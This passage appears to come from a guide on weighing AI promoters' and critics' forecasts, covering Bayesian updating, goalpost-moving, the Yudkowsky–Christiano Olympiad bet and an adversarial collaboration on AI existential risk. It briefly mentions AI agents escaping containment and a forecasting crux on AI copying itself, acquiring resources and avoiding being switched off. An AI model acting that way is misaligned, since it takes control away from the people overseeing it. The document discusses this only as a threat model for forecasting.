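A track record is most useful for judging predictions about similar questions. The 421 forecasters have earned some trust about next year's test scores, but much less about next year's revenue. Mayland's care with rules is valuable when an official body decides the answer, but it doesn't show that he understands how neural networks learn. How far ahead a prediction looks also matters. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were as good at telling which events would happen as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. That is an advantage of about eight months, but many disputes about AI concern decades.

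Suppose promoter A gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would prove a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, and critic B gave it 10 per cent. The proofs of 2026 favour A's view of AI in mathematics by a factor of 5. A and B also disagree about whether AI will replace most office workers by 2032. A judge might think there is a one in five chance that the two disputes turn on the same thing, such as how fast models improve in general. Otherwise, the judge thinks, the mathematics is irrelevant to the jobs, and a proof had a 30 per cent chance of arriving whoever is right about them. The likelihood ratio for A's view of jobs is then

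(0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.34 / 0.26 ≈ 1.3

If the judge put the chance that A was right about jobs at 50 per cent before the proofs, A's success in mathematics should raise it to only 57 per cent. Evidence about jobs, such as how firms use the models, would probably move the judge further. Similarly, a critic's being right about driverless cars in 2020 should add only a little weight to their current prediction that AI will stall in medicine.

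In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament on world events, for the first time. An analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute in July had found the best AI systems as accurate as superforecasters. But an official usually wants to know what will happen if a law passes, not just whether it will pass. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers expect the gap to shrink gradually and are preparing a new test to measure it.

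## Agreeing in advance what would settle the dispute

A prediction can come true without changing anyone's mind. The side that got it wrong often decides that the prediction was about the wrong thing, and sometimes that side is right. Such objections are much easier to judge if promoters and critics agree on the terms before the result arrives.

### Moving the goalposts

People move the goalposts when they change the standard for a claim because they dislike the result. For example, someone might say that AI will never win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, then dismiss school competitions as soon as it does. A fair refinement also changes the standard, but it does so because the test turned out not to measure what both sides had in mind.

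The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) reports that a review of 445 AI benchmarks found many lacked scientific rigour. In Transformer's *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, the reviewers say that about half of the papers they read never clearly defined what they meant to measure. Exams written for people can also mislead when given to AI. A writer in Communications of the ACM objects to headlines saying that ChatGPT beats students on law school tests, because readers take them to mean that it is as competent as a law student. A law exam covers only a little of what a lawyer does. It works for people because those who can answer the questions can usually learn the rest of the job, which may not be true of a language model.

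To tell a refinement from an excuse, a judge can look at what the person said about the test when the results favored them. A critic who quoted the low ARC-AGI-3 scores in March 2026 can't credibly say in November that the test never meant anything. The judge can also ask what the person would accept instead. Someone refining a test can usually say what the old result showed and name a better test, while someone making excuses tends to do neither.

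Most people who move the goalposts are probably sincere. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls disagreeing with his wife, Anne Treisman, also a psychologist, about an effect they were studying together. He would design an experiment, and she would agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would find a plausible reason within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she designed an experiment against his theory. Before an experiment, it is hard to see how your theory could produce the result your opponent predicts, but once you know the result, you only have to find a small change to your theory that would explain it.

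### Sending the news back twenty years

A week after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Scott Aaronson proposed a way round this problem. He recalls that twenty years ago, sceptical computer scientists like him said they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AI solved major mathematical problems, perhaps even a Millennium problem. He imagines sending the news of September 2026 back to 2006 and asking whether he would have agreed that it looked like the start of an AI "Singularity", the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition. He thinks the honest answer is yes, and adds "No backsies". He says people who answer differently are playing a "shell game", in which whatever AI has just done never counts and the real test is always the next thing.

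The test is appealing because the sceptic of 2006 had no result to explain away yet. Aaronson's list also contains several quite different signs, which are harder to dismiss together than one at a time. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports a similar argument from the writer's friend, who thought most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike.

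But the people of 2006 may have been wrong about what their signs would show. In 1965 many people would have taken a computer chess champion as proof that machines could think as generally as we do. But the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could do almost nothing except play chess. People could fairly conclude that chess had been a bad test, even if they had relied on it and were now changing their standard. Aaronson's test shows that someone has changed their standard, though not whether they were right to. A sceptic in 2006, for example, may have assumed that a machine able to solve a Millennium problem could easily do housework too, but Aaronson mentions that he still unloads the dishwasher himself.

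The test also depends on people correctly remembering what they believed twenty years ago, so it works best on those who left a record. A critic who wrote in 2006 that an AI solving a Millennium problem would change their mind should now either change it or explain what they have since learned about that criterion.

### Musk and LeCun

After Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed the world to the Singularity. Yann LeCun replied on 22 November that we still don't have "level-5" autonomous driving, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could (NDTV, 2026). Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, he said, while companies like Musk's have billions of hours of driving data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and called this "a rather strange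 kind of superintelligence".

Some users accused LeCun of missing the obvious. One said that the 17-year-old had actually had 17 years of training, and another that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Both points have some merit, but those cars work only in certain areas, so they aren't level 5. On the most charitable reading, LeCun was making a point about the definition. If "superintelligence" means being better than people at everything, one ordinary task that AI can't do shows that it hasn't arrived. He isn't changing his standard by saying so unless he had earlier agreed that a famous proof would settle the matter.

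Musk's declaration is reasonable too if he meant that AI had done intellectual work that no mathematician had managed since 1859. But in December 2024 he had predicted AI that would exceed the intelligence of any single human, which sounds like a claim about intelligence in general. Proving a theorem together with a mathematician is a much narrower achievement for a model. Critics make the standard harder to meet after the fact, while promoters often make it easier by treating success at one task as success at all of them, as the headlines about law exams do.

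NDTV notes that there is no agreed threshold for superintelligence, so Musk and LeCun could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it had arrived.

### Setting the terms

The simplest remedy is to write down beforehand what would change your mind:

1. State the claim so that it names the system, the deed and the deadline.
2. Give your probability that it is true.
3. Say what your probability would become after each possible result.
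4. Name the person or body whose decision you will accept.

If success on the agreed test would raise your confidence in the claim, failure must lower it. Your confidence now must equal the average of your confidence after each result, weighted by how likely that result is. Anyone who expects to become more confident whatever the result should already be more confident.

Two people who disagree can look for a crux, a question whose answer would change at least one of their minds. For example, a promoter may think AI will replace most junior programmers by 2030 because it will soon finish week-long projects alone, while a critic thinks it won't because people will still have to check the code. Each asks the other, "If you turned out to be wrong about your reason, would you change your mind?" If the critic says yes, they have a crux and can turn it into something measurable, such as how many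 hours firms spend reviewing AI's code in 2028. If the critic says no, checking the code wasn't the real reason, and they should keep looking.

A bet makes both sides state their predictions exactly, and whoever is wrong loses money. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Marcus and Remmelt agreed that Marcus would pay $25,000 if the AI market crashed by the end of 2026, and Remmelt would pay $5,000 if it didn't. Those stakes break even if the probability of a crash is 5/(5 + 25), or about 17 per cent. They admitted that a crash is hard to define, and settled on at least two of three events: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and a quarter in which Nvidia's data centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion. These limits are so low that share prices could halve without triggering any of them, so if Marcus wins, as seems almost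 certain, a critic could still fairly say that the market had been overpriced.

A bet also needs a test whose answers neither side already has. The Olympiad sets new problems every July, which makes it unusually suitable. The rules of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* excluded contests from previous years, because a model might have seen the solutions in training. Shortly before the 2025 contest, someone who had bet on the outcome wrote there that he would concede given a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had fully solved enough of the new problems for gold.

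### The Olympiad bet

The best-known bet of this kind was between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers on the dangers of AI. They had argued at length in 2021 about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive, and looked for something they could check. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 per cent chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold under contest conditions in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this less than 8 per cent, and gave less than 4 per cent to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

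Christiano also wrote that if AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 per cent to perhaps 40. By the rule above, if it didn't, he should have lowered it slightly, to about 24. He warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and had little bearing on his deeper disagreements with Yudkowsky. Because he wrote this more than three years before he lost, a judge can take it at face value rather than as an attempt to play down the loss.

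In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached only the silver standard, and they needed two to three days and experts to translate the problems. On 21 July 2025, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a new Gemini model had solved five of the six problems within the contest's 4.5-hour limit, scoring 35 out of 42 points. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the answers but didn't check the model or how Google had run it. OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier. Willison reports in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. So Christiano did better on his prediction about the hardest problem, but a comment under his post reports that he confirmed losing the main bet.

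A judge who had thought Yudkowsky and Christiano equally likely to be right should now raise their confidence in Yudkowsky's view from 50 to 67 per cent, because he gave this outcome a probability of 16 per cent and Christiano gave it 8, a likelihood ratio of 2. Christiano called this one "bit" of credit, meaning a doubling of the odds. He would have gained only about an eighth of a bit if AI had failed, because both men expected it to fail. The table shows how these figures would have differed if Yudkowsky had given a higher probability and Christiano had stayed at 8 per cent.

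| Yudkowsky's probability of gold | Likelihood ratio of a gold | Judge's confidence in Yudkowsky after a gold | After no gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2 | 67% | 48% |
| 50% | 6.25 | 86% | 35% |
| 90% | 11.25 | 92% | 10% |

Even 67 per cent is probably too high. One reader objected that neither man had spent much time on the question, and Christiano agreed that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each of them, not their whole views of AI. More bets would have helped, since seven independent wins for Yudkowsky at these odds would have made the ratio 128. But they couldn't find any other clear disagreement that would be settled soon enough. By the time the result came in, another reader had lost track of what the original argument was about.

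*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a similar bet, with written conditions and a named adjudicator. The other bettor, Michael Vassar, asked how to turn winning such bets into "people actually updating". Going by the arithmetic, people probably shouldn't update much on a single bet unless the two sides' odds were far apart.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design and carry out together to test their disagreement. The participants disagreed about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. Their dispute was mainly about danger rather than capability, so "sceptic" here means someone who thinks the danger is small.

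For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 22 people. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the 2022 tournament and explained their reasoning well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the institute expected to put the risk above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

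They debated for eight weeks on a private forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also read Holden Karnofsky's essays on the most important century and questioned outside experts on AI risk, so they had more opportunity to change their minds than the concerned participants did.

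| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Extinction or another very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

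Even the small fall from 25 to 20 per cent had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the group made forecasts on several dozen, nearly all due to be settled by 2030. The one that would bring the two sides closest together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median sceptic gave this a 1 per cent chance and, if it happened, would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe tenfold, to 1 per cent. The concerned participants gave it a 25 per cent chance and would lower their estimate by about two points if it didn't happen. On average, the answer would close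 only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides.

For each side, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant's estimate of extinction risk would drop to 6 per cent if, by 2030, three of five named alignment researchers (who study how to make AI do what people intend) had halved theirs. The median sceptic's estimate would not change in that case, but it would rise to 1 per cent if the typical superforecaster came to put the risk at 5 per cent or more. This fits Neil Levy's view that people extend trust outwards from those they already trust.

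Progress in AI's abilities was a weak crux. One question was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20 per cent chance and the concerned participants gave it 10 per cent. If it happened, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12 per cent and the median concerned participant would put it at 20 per cent, so neither would change their estimate much. By their own account, results like the proofs of 2026 would do very little to settle their dispute.

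### Why so few minds changed

Ignorance of the other side's arguments seems to explain only a little of the disagreement. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments fairly well, although a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics left out one of the concerned group's main points, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says there is no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement. That is true, but the institute chose participants for their firm, opposing views, so they may have been harder to persuade than most people.

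Arithmetic also limited how much the sceptics could expect to change their minds. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently think there is more than a one in ten chance of later putting it at 1 per cent, because a tenth of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent.

The disagreement probably persisted mainly because the two groups had different priors and the discussion produced hardly any new evidence. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within a lifetime, whereas the concerned group thought it extraordinary to claim that we would survive alongside something much cleverer than us, given what happened to large mammals when people arrived. The sceptics also distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and wanted to see AI do something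 dangerous first. No event within eight weeks could have tested either view.

The study also showed that people are poor at predicting what would change their minds. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two escalating disasters in which AI killed people would raise the risk to 37 per cent. After about an hour, the median answer was 17 per cent, lower than before they imagined the disasters. Several had also expected new policies to barely change their estimates, yet political attention moved some of them most. Writing down your terms is still worthwhile, but they deserve more than ten minutes' thought.

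Kahneman, who introduced the term "adversarial collaboration", found that his own collaborations rarely changed anybody's mind, and he came to believe that people hardly ever change their minds about anything important. He therefore designed his procedure to account for people's skill at explaining away unwelcome results. Both sides accept beforehand that the first experiment won't settle the matter, each may then propose another, and an arbiter records what everyone predicted.

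Kahneman thought the method was worthwhile anyway. Researchers unconsciously design experiments that favour their own theories, while an opponent pushes for experiments that might contradict those theories. In all three of his experimental collaborations, both sides made predictions that failed. He also spent six or seven years writing a paper with Gary Klein, who admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted. They agreed on three conditions for trusting it, but neither changed his general outlook. Kahneman's experiments produced results while the opponents were still working together, but the institute's participants have to wait until 2030 for most of their results and until 2100 for the answer they care about.

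### When the terms can't be agreed

Some claims are too vague or too distant to settle this way. "AI will never really understand anything" has no deadline and no agreed test. Yudkowsky suggested betting on whether the world economy would double over a four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was willing, but pointed out that Yudkowsky was unlikely to win until the end was close, when he would have little use for the money.

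Opponents may also refuse. When Kahneman offered to collaborate with two former friends who had attacked his work, they turned him down, and one said a controversy would be more interesting. A refusal doesn't prove bad faith, since the terms may be unfair or the person may dislike gambling. A judge who can't get both sides to agree can still write down privately, before the next big announcement, what evidence in it would change their own mind.

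Officials often can't wait for a crux to resolve, and sometimes they don't need to. The institute also asked participants how likely AI was to kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant put the chance at 32 per cent and the median sceptic at 1 per cent. One sceptic wrote that a 1 per cent chance should prompt the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance, because both are "too damn high".
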